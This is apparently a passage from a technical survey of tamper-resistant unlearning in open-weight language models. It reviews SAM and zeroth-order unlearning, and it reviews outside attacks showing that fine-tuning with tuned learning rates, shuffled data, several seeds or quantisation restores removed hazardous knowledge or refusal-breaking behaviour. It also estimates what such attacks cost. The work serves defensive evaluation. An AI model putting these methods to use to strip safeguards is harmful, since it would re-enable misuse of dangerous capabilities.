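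Other groups have kept the nested structure. SOPHON, which Jiangyi Deng and others proposed in 2024 for image classifiers and small image generators, alternates between suppressing a simulated fine-tuning run and repairing the model's ordinary abilities. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to the language model Llama-3-8B, general accuracy in the biology experiment fell to 27.2%, little better than guessing, despite heavy tuning.

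In 2025, Debdeep Sanyal, Manodeep Ray and Murari Mandal introduced AntiDote, a more recent method for language models. It uses bi-level adversarial training, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies larger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken when the attacker keeps training.

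## Training against small worst-case changes to weights

TAR is expensive mainly because it simulates a 64-step attack for every update. A cheaper defence leaves out the attack and considers only its result. Fine-tuning on any text ends up adding some vector $\delta$ to the weights, so the defender can require the model to keep forgetting after every possible change up to a chosen length $\rho$, however an attacker might arrive at it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write this as

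$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten well, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The attacker wants to raise $\ell_f$. This objective is the general adversarial objective again, with $\mathcal{A}$ containing every weight change of length at most $\rho$.

### One gradient in place of an attack

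The technique comes from image recognition. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to make classifiers more accurate on images they had not seen in training. SAM looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low under any small change to them. In one case it cut a network's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6%.

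Nobody can search every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, so SAM approximates. For a small $\delta$, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\delta\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla\ell_f(\theta)$$

Only the second term depends on $\delta$. It equals $\|\delta\|\,\|g\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$ and has the full length allowed:

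$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and $\rho=0.1$, then $\delta^*=(0.06,\,0.08)$, and the loss rises by about $\rho\|g\|=0.5$.

For each update, the program computes $g$ on a batch of forget-set text and temporarily adds $\delta^*$ to the weights. It computes the forget gradient again at that point, removes $\delta^*$, and applies the new gradient to the original weights, together with an ordinary retain gradient:

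$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)+\lambda\nabla\ell_r(\theta)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Because $\delta^*$ itself depends on $\theta$, the exact gradient would also include second derivatives. Foret and colleagues drop them, much as TAR does with its straight-through gradient, and keeping them made the results worse in an early experiment. The extra gradient is cheap compared with a simulated attack. When Lang and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books with NPO, SAM raised the running time from 19 to 36 minutes.

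### Flat and sharp solutions

Suppose two unlearned models have the same forget loss, and each is at a local minimum of that loss. If an attacker changes the weights by a distance $s$ in some direction, the loss rises by $\tfrac12 c s^2$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. Let $c$ be 1 for the first model and 100 for the second. A change of 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second. To raise the first model's loss by 0.5, the attacker would have to change its weights by 1, which is ten times as far.

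Ordinary gradient descent can stop at either solution, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of both valleys. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting point 0.01 from the bottom of the sharp valley, the gradient is $100\times0.01=1$, and one step lands exactly at the bottom. From the same starting point, SAM with $\rho=0.1$ uses the gradient at 0.11, which is 11, so the step overshoots to −0.10. The next step goes to +0.10, and the weight keeps bouncing between the two. In the flat valley, the same procedure settles to within about 0.0005 of the bottom. SAM therefore makes it hard for training to settle in a sharp valley, and in a real model the bouncing may move the weights to a flatter one.

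The picture is only local, and fine-tuning goes a long way beyond it. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, and their algorithm measures it over the whole weight vector. The first step of the Adam optimiser moves almost every weight by about the learning rate. At $2\times10^{-5}$, one of the rates that TAR trained against, the combined length of these changes over Zephyr-7B's 7.2 billion weights is

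$$2\times10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7.2\times10^{9}}\approx1.7$$

or 170 times $\rho$. The attacker then computes a new gradient and steps again, perhaps hundreds of times, along a path that may curve away from the direction SAM defended. A valley can also be flat at the bottom and steep a little further out. So if SAM helps against fine-tuning, the reason can't be that the attack stays within $\rho$. Training for flatness at a tiny scale would have to make the model harder to restore at much larger distances too, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

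### Relearning experiments

Fan and colleagues added SAM to three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, with biosecurity text as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 20, 40 or 60 forget-set examples for one pass, or on 20 examples for up to three passes, and averaged the results over five random draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent, converted from the paper's effectiveness scores. The original model scores about 64% on WMDP-Bio and 58% on MMLU.

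| Method | MMLU before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

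SAM helped in every comparison. With NPO, it lowered the recovery fraction from 0.45 to 0.11 after 20 examples and from 0.97 to 0.76 after 60. Based on interpolation between the NPO results, an attacker needs 60 examples to recover as much from the SAM model as about 33 would recover from the plain NPO model. Needing this extra data is a real obstacle only if hazardous text is scarce. The experiment also stopped at 60 examples, while the score was still rising.

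In the last two columns, the attacker goes through 60 examples, either 60 different ones or the same 20 three times. Plain NPO fails equally badly in both tests, but with SAM the model reaches 55% after the 60 different examples and only 41% after the repeated 20. The variety of the attacker's text matters more here than the length of training.

SAM itself reduced general ability only a little, but NPO had already reduced it a lot. The most resistant model in the table has lost nearly half of the original model's MMLU accuracy above guessing. RMU, which preserves general ability, gained the least from SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can change them all. They found that applying SAM's perturbation to layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7 made the model more resistant. Another reason may be that raising RMU's forget loss moves activations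 away from a random vector, which need not restore any knowledge, whereas raising NPO's makes forgotten text more likely, which is what the attacker wants.

Fan and colleagues also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Randomised smoothing averages it over random weight changes in place of the worst one. A gradient penalty adds $\rho\|g\|$ to the loss, which is what SAM's objective approximately amounts to:

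$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|g\|$$

Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient over a short step along its own direction, and weight averaging averages several checkpoints from the training run. All four methods beat plain NPO in every attack. After an attack with 60 examples, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%, close to SAM's 55%. SAM's lead was larger after three passes over 20 examples, where it held accuracy to 41%. Curvature regularisation came next at 48%, and the others reached 57% or 58%.

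The gains were smaller for copyrighted text. In a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, relearning raised the verbatim reproduction score from zero to 67.5 out of 100 with plain NPO and to 58.4 with SAM. For BBC news articles, the scores after relearning were 56.6 and 51.5, compared with 58.3 before any unlearning, so almost all of the verbatim reproduction returned with either method.

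SAM's effect depends on the size of $\rho$. At 0.001, it did little for the Harry Potter model. At 0.1, the model still scored zero on both forget-set tests before the attack, but its score on the retain set fell to 23.9, compared with 34.7 for plain NPO. These figures don't match Fan and colleagues' explanation that the perturbations stopped the model from forgetting effectively.

### Why jailbreaks became harder too

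Fan and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts. These undid much of the forgetting from plain NPO, but none of the forgetting from NPO with SAM or randomised smoothing. Compared with the original model, plain NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, while the smoothed versions had changed them substantially. A prompt that gets an unlearned model to produce the first words of an answer can often get the rest, so this difference probably explains part of the result.

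There is also a mathematical link between weights and inputs. Suppose that a prompt shifts the vector $x$ entering a weight matrix $W$ by $u$. The output moves by $Wu$, and so it would if the prompt had stayed the same and the attacker had changed the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{(Wu)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

because $\Delta W\,x=Wu$. This change has length $\|Wu\|/\|x\|$, which is small when $x$ is long. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), which extends sharpness-aware unlearning to models that handle images as well as text, cites theoretical work on a similar duality between SAM and adversarial training.

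As with changes to activations, the match holds for one input at a time, so a single small $\Delta W$ may not reproduce the effect of every prompt. Choi, Yang and Park (2026) rightly warn in *SAUL* that robustness to weight changes doesn't by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks. Their method applies SAM to both the retain and forget losses to find weights at which the retain loss stays low and the forget set stays hard to predict, even after the worst small change. It stops training for further forgetting once the model has forgotten enough.

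A model can also resist jailbreaks simply because it is damaged. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under heavier attacks: 100 training steps on the forget set, 250 steps on unrelated tasks, and optimised prompts. SAM improved NPO's resistance to all three. But NPO and similar methods did much worse on open-ended tasks than would be expected from their multiple-choice scores. When asked an open question about RNA viruses, the NPO model just repeated a meaningless string. The researchers suggest that this loss of fluency may be one reason why models unlearned with NPO-like methods are hard to jailbreak.

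### Less precise optimisers

Lang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, kept the unlearning losses and changed only the optimiser. They found, surprisingly, that optimisers with less information about the loss often made the unlearning harder to undo.

One way to reduce the information is to keep only the sign of each number in the update, so that every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. A more drastic way is to use no gradients at all. A zeroth-order optimiser moves the weights a short distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses. Averaged over $q$ directions, its estimate of the gradient is

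$$\widehat{\nabla}\ell(\theta)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\ell(\theta+\mu u_i)-\ell(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Lang and colleagues also built a hybrid that alternates between blocks of Adam steps and blocks of zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. The table gives scores out of 100 for verbatim reproduction of the Harry Potter books, before and after 4-bit quantisation. The original model scores 99.8 at full precision and 85.3 at 4 bits.

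| Optimiser | NPO, full precision | NPO, 4-bit | Gradient difference, full precision | Gradient difference, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 0 | 60.5 |
| SGD, signs only | 0 | 15.6 | 0 | 36.5 |
| Adam, signs only | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 23.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0 | 34.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| SAM | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

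The zeroth-order optimiser was stable but imprecise. It did not remove all of the text, and with NPO it lowered the retain-set score to 36.6, compared with 53.7 for Adam. The hybrid kept that score at 54.8, and the model trained with it reproduced none of the text after quantisation. Sophia, an optimiser that uses more information than Adam, did worse than Adam on the forget set after quantisation.

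The ranking was similar under relearning, except that the sign-based optimisers only occasionally beat Adam. On both the Harry Potter books and WMDP-Bio, the hybrid withstood relearning better than SAM. On WMDP-Bio, the zeroth-order optimiser did better still when the attacker made many passes over 40 examples.

### What produces the gain?

None of these optimisers simulates an attacker, so a search for the worst change can't be necessary for the benefit. Smoothing is an obvious alternative explanation. On average, the zeroth-order estimate is proportional to the gradient of a loss blurred over nearby weights. For small random changes with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight,

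$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big]\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Minimising this favours flat solutions without looking for an attack.

But smoothing doesn't fully explain the resistance to relearning, since randomised smoothing with ordinary gradients uses nearly the same blurred loss and withstood relearning less well. Lang and colleagues think that the zeroth-order optimiser reaches a different region of weight space. To test this, they blended pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Scores stayed roughly constant across blends of the Adam and sign-based models, which suggests that both lie in one valley, but not across blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models. The solutions therefore differ, but the test doesn't show that this difference causes the resistance.

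*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) indirectly supports the view that flatness is not the only factor that matters. Classifiers trained with SAM on photographs of house numbers were more stable under unlearning than ordinary ones, but they did not match classifiers trained far past the point of fitting their data. The paper attributes the remaining advantage of these longer-trained classifiers to a cleaner separation between internal representations.

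Some of the hybrid's success may simply come from moving the weights further. Lang and colleagues searched learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for Adam, but from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, so the hybrid's Adam steps could be several times larger. On WMDP, they also gave the zeroth-order and hybrid runs 400 steps instead of 150. Zhang and colleagues had already found that larger updates survive quantisation better. Comparing the methods at equal distances from the original model would help to separate the effect of distance from that of the optimiser.

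Damage to the models does not easily explain their resistance in every case. On three tests of common sense, truthfulness and science, Zephyr-7B averaged 53.3% before unlearning. After NPO, it averaged 33.1% with Adam, 26.7% with SAM, 35.9% with the hybrid and 41.1% with the zeroth-order optimiser. SAM's resistance is less impressive because its score is close to guessing. The zeroth-order model was more capable than the Adam model and its lost knowledge was harder to restore, although it had forgotten less to begin with.

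### Tampering outside the tests

Fan and colleagues' original study of SAM tested relearning and jailbreaks but not quantisation. Lang and colleagues tested 4-bit quantisation and found that SAM reduced verbatim reproduction afterwards in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, which used gradient difference on news articles, reproduction was slightly higher with SAM (28.3) than with Adam (26.2). These tests all used copyrighted text, and the weakness to quantisation may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. In the later benchmark of twelve methods, 4-bit quantisation raised an NPO model's knowledge of Harry Potter from 2.1 to 30.3 but left another NPO model's WMDP accuracy at 28%.

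Neither study tested pruning, merging, steering or removing directions. Pruning would be a demanding test. Łucki and colleagues pruned 0.9% of the weights in an RMU model, or about 65 million. Even if those weights had a typical size of only 0.001, the change would have a length of about 8, which is 800 times $\rho$. The jailbreak result is the closest available evidence on attacks on activations. It is encouraging, but a prompt gives an attacker far less control over the activations than access to the weights does.

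## How the defences fared when others attacked them

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defences. They chose the attacks and settings, and could keep improving the defence until it withstood them. When other researchers attacked the same methods, most of the resistance disappeared. Where it remained, the model was usually much less useful.

### Eight unlearning methods, eleven attacks

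In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They trained each model on 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia, and saved it at eight points during training, which gave them weak and strong versions of each method. They also included a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had published, for a total of 65 models.

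Four of the eight methods were gradient difference, RMU, RMU with LAT, and TAR. The fifth, representation rerouting (RR), is another name for circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* tested with and without LAT. The other three were Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate someone who knows nothing about the subject; Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise; and PullBack & proJect (PB&J), which finds projections of the activations that damage performance on the forget set and little else. The team included designers of LAT, RepNoise and ELM, so it had no obvious reason to make those methods look bad.

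Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, with methods ranging from a handwritten preamble to automated searches for strings of tokens. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed its embeddings, one perturbed its activations at layer 5, and one pruned 15% of its weights. Three fine-tuned it, either with LoRA on Wikipedia text, with LoRA on biology papers, or by updating all its weights on biology papers. Every attack had to work for any question, so none could succeed by pushing the model towards one particular answer.

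The table shows the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. WMDP-Bio and MMLU accuracy are in per cent. MT-Bench scores, which are based on written answers and so reflect loss of fluency, run from 0 to 1. The recovery fractions are for the most effective tampering attack and are calculated from an original accuracy of 70%.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Recovery fraction | MMLU | MT-Bench |
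|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.70 | 59 | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.84 | 60 | 0.71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.91 | 61 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 1.02 | 59 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.19 | 54 | 0.12 |

For the three methods not shown, the recovery fraction was between 0.85 and 0.93.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack. In one test, a single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps are enough to undo current unlearning methods, although their listed settings include runs of up to 50 steps.

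LAT did not help here. RMU with LAT ended seven points higher than RMU alone, partly because it had unlearned less to begin with. Each row is a single checkpoint, so the gap is only weak evidence that LAT does harm. Che and colleagues' attackers trained on 64 or 400 examples, and in earlier tests the advantage of activation defences had faded under larger attacks.

The RR row shows how misleading testing with prompts alone can be. The best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Tampering also took less computation. The automated prompt searches that follow gradients needed about 2,500 to 25,600 forward passes through the model, while Che and colleagues count at most 16 for fine-tuning. The better of their two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

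### A defence that holds because the model is broken

To rank the methods, Che and colleagues calculate an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

$M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, and $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio. $U$ is general usefulness, a weighted average of MT-Bench (one half), MMLU (one quarter) and AGIEval (one quarter). The original model scores 0, and a model that falls to chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio but loses no general usefulness scores 1.

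For TAR, $W$ fell by 0.42, but $U$ fell from 0.65 to 0.27, so its score is $(0.42-0.38)/0.45$, or about 0.09. RR scored highest at 0.96, and ELM scored 0.95. The formula doesn't measure resistance to attack, so a method can rank first even if an attack then recovers nine-tenths of what it removed.

TAR was the only method that withstood the tampering attacks. Che and colleagues write that only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 10 points, although the largest gain in their table is 8. They are unimpressed because the model often struggled to write fluent text, and a low score after an attack means little if the model could hardly hold a conversation before it. But gradient difference had also damaged fluency, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and an attacker still restored most of that model's knowledge of biology. Poor fluency therefore does not guarantee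 resistance, and TAR's training probably contributed to its resistance.

Che and colleagues may also have tested a weak version of TAR. They trained their own with 200 outer steps of 16 inner steps each, or 3,200 simulated attacker steps, and used batches of two examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had used 48,000 attacker steps and much larger batches. Their published model would be a better guide to how well TAR works, and another group examined it closely.

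### Small choices that changed the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the tests from the TAR and RepNoise papers, changing one detail at a time. They attacked the designers' published models only by fine-tuning, which the designers had said both defences could resist. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to keep refusing harmful requests. Its designers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of them after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

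That test had always used the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most damaging of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as a model with no defence.

They also reran three attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the reruns, but for all three attacks the best of five runs passed 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model. In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed or fail depending on how it was initialised.

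Luck of this kind favours the attacker, who can try again. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each run of an attack independently succeeds with probability $p=0.2$, a defender who runs it once will usually see it fail. An attacker who runs it five times has a 0.67 probability of succeeding at least once, and twenty runs raise that to 0.99.

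Both original papers used custom training code. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, the attacks became more reliable against both defences.

Changing the learning-rate schedule had an even clearer effect. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model with the original settings, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that they damage the model before it can relearn anything. Fine-tuning with a schedule that started at a lower learning rate avoided the spike in loss and consistently restored the knowledge, even when the attacker trained on retain-set text.

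If they are right, part of TAR's resistance came from attacks getting stuck at the start of training, and the knowledge was still recoverable. This would also explain why a very low learning rate worked so well against TAR in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests.

Even without tampering, changing how the questions were asked could raise accuracy. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama-3 expects, let the model write freely, and had people or GPT-4o identify its answers. Accuracy rose to above 45%. Cleaning the training data fixed this in the second TAR model, but that model was worse at answering harmless questions about biology. It often produced nonsense when asked something like "What is microbiology?"

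The TAR paper measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the second model. The results below are out of 100, except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

| Test | Undefended model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
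| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The collapse in mathematics does not show up in MMLU scores, because a model can pick the right letter with one token, while a worked solution needs many coherent tokens in a row. The last row shows a different side effect, in which a defence meant to make the model safer in biology weakened its refusals elsewhere.

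The conversation scores are hard to reconcile with those of Che and colleagues. Qi and colleagues' 5.3 is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 in the other study. Che and colleagues' 65 models included the same published model, and their table is supposed to show the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. If they had measured 0.53 for that model's conversation and the other figures were unchanged, its unlearning score would have been about 0.54, and it would have been the version of TAR in the table. Perhaps the two groups graded answers differently, or Che and colleagues chose only among the versions they had trained themselves. Both studies found that TAR damages conversational ability, but the 0.12 is not a settled measure of how much.

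### Attackers who tune their settings

If a defence can hold at one learning rate and fail at another, someone has to search for the settings that break it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, automated that search. For each pairing of model and attack, their software tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that leaves the model reasonably capable:

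$$\max_{s}\ H\big(a_s(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U\big(a_s(\theta)\big)\ \ge\ 0.9\,U(\theta)$$

Here $a_s(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$ with settings $s$. $H$ is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, high when the model answers harmful requests in convincing detail. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Without the condition on $U$, the search can end with a model that complies with every request but answers few questions correctly. When Hossain and colleagues removed the condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

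Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. The worst case for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the largest improvement they single out among the defended models, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format. The condition on $U$ does not correct for the loss, because it compares the attacked model with the defended model before the attack, so an attacker on TAR only had to keep accuracy above about 16%.

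Published checkpoints might have been unrepresentative, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still failed to prevent the attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

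Several of these methods were built for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. With its tuned settings, one of them, Booster, lowered harmfulness after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. This could be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on data they have not checked carefully. Against the full attack, no version of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82.

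These results all concern refusal, which TAR protected far less well than it suppressed knowledge, even in its designers' tests. TamperBench is therefore more useful here as a method of testing than as evidence about unlearning. Its nine attacks are also less varied than they might appear, because eight fine-tune the model and the other perturbs embeddings.

### Scoring the whole attack

A test that looks only at the end of an attack cannot distinguish a model that gave way at step 50 from one that held until step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results in a tamper resistance integral:

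$$\text{TRI}=\frac1T\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the length of the attack. Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. (Their formula leaves out the division by $T$, but the published scores are all below 1 and only make sense with it.)

TRI multiplies safety by capability before averaging over the attack, so a model scores above zero only if it is safe and useful at the same time. A model that is perfectly safe but completely useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second, has a TRI of zero. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability, both 0.5, would instead give 0.25.

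The published TAR model came last of the eleven models tested, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. The safety figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 8% on WMDP-Bio. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the software could read, and those failures counted as safety.

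The top scores are harder to interpret. A Llama-3 model with LAT scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama-3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. Changing only the attacker's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between the two. Phi-3-Mini, which has no specific defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. Under the scoring formula, a model that never knew much about dangerous biology gets the same credit as one that withstood an attack. Comparing a defended model with its own undefended original would be a clearer test of the defence.

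A biology exam is also a poor test of the RR model in TamperTest's sample configuration. Its designers trained it to stop answering harmful requests, which is why Che and colleagues used it in their jailbreak experiments. It was not one of the models unlearned on the WMDP biology texts.

The integral also counts every point in the attack equally. Someone who holds the weights can save a copy every few steps and keep the best one, so they need only one copy with high capability and low safety. TRI is better read as a rough measure of how long an attack takes than as a measure of how badly it can end. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate throughout, which TAR had trained against. Each score is based on 100 questions per benchmark, so a single accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

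### What a fair test needs

Someone testing a defence should use attacks that its designers did not have in mind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that safeguards trained to withstand fine-tuning also failed against much simpler attacks without fine-tuning. Designers cannot easily test for this themselves, because once they see an attack succeed they naturally adjust the defence to it, as Tamirisa and colleagues did with the mixed attack.

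Che and colleagues found a way round this problem. Their team included staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, who kept a prompt attack secret from the other authors so that the people who built the defences could not tune them to it. The same arrangement would work for tampering. A defence's designers could give the weights to an outside group, which could attack them with methods it never publishes in detail.

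The attacker also needs time to try different settings and random seeds, and the report should give the worst result for the defence as well as the average. This search introduces a small bias. If 40 settings are equally effective and each measured score has an independent random error of 2 points, the best of the 40 will look about 4 points better than it is. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the result on another avoids this bias.

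Evaluators should measure general ability both before and after the attack. Before it, they should compare the defended model with the undefended one on tasks that require writing, because most of TAR's damage didn't show up in multiple-choice scores. After it, they should check whether the model is still useful to the attacker. A badly damaged model is of little use, but a more careful attacker may avoid the damage.

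More than one measure of hazardous knowledge would also help. Che and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.64) across their models between WMDP-Bio accuracy and results on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. After they adjusted for this correlation, however, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted results on the other test.

Finally, there is the cost of the attack, which papers usually give in training steps. A step has no fixed size. In TamperTest, each step used 8 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 16,384 tokens. Che and colleagues' attackers cut texts off at 512 tokens, and some of their steps used 8 texts, for at most 4,096 tokens. Tokens convert into money fairly well. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so an attack of $T$ steps needs about

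$$C\approx 6\,N\,B\,L\,T$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of weights, $B$ the number of texts in a batch and $L$ their length in tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model and TamperTest's 500 steps, this comes to

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times8\times2{,}048\times500\approx3.9\times10^{17}$$

An A100, a graphics processor from 2020, can do about $1.2\times10^{14}$ operations per second in practice, so the attack takes a little under one GPU-hour. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the attack costs about two dollars, and a search over 40 settings costs under a hundred. A defence that resists 500 steps instead of 50 therefore adds only a few dollars to the attacker's computing bill. The attacker's time, skill and access to suitable text may be worth much more, but hardly anyone measures them.

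Qi and colleagues suggest a useful way to state the result, based on the security ratings given to safes. In the United States, a TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defence could carry a similar label listing the kinds of tampering, the number of tries and the amount of compute it had survived, and how much it had reduced the model's performance.

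### Where "several hundred steps" comes from

Casper and colleagues judge that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers lasts only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They contrast this with papers proposing defences, which often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

Part of that contrast comes from counting steps on one side and examples on the other. Training on 10,000 examples takes about 156 steps with a batch size of 64 and 1,250 with a batch size of 8. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but write "steps" on both sides, which makes the gap look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports. Comparing the claims in tokens would be safest.

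Still, the judgement fits the individual results. Ordinary unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps, and in Che and colleagues' tests often within one. The limit is higher mainly because of TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had narrowed their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds, and Qi and colleagues broke the published model with attacks of 1,000 steps. Casper and colleagues cite 13 papers for the figure but give no calculation, so it is an informed summary of the field rather than a measurement. They also note that methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's knowledge and fluency.

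The most durable defences have held for several hundred steps under some of the attacks that outsiders tried. This does not guarantee that they will withstand every shorter attack, because a defence can last for 500 steps with one optimiser and fail much sooner with another.

### Testing before release

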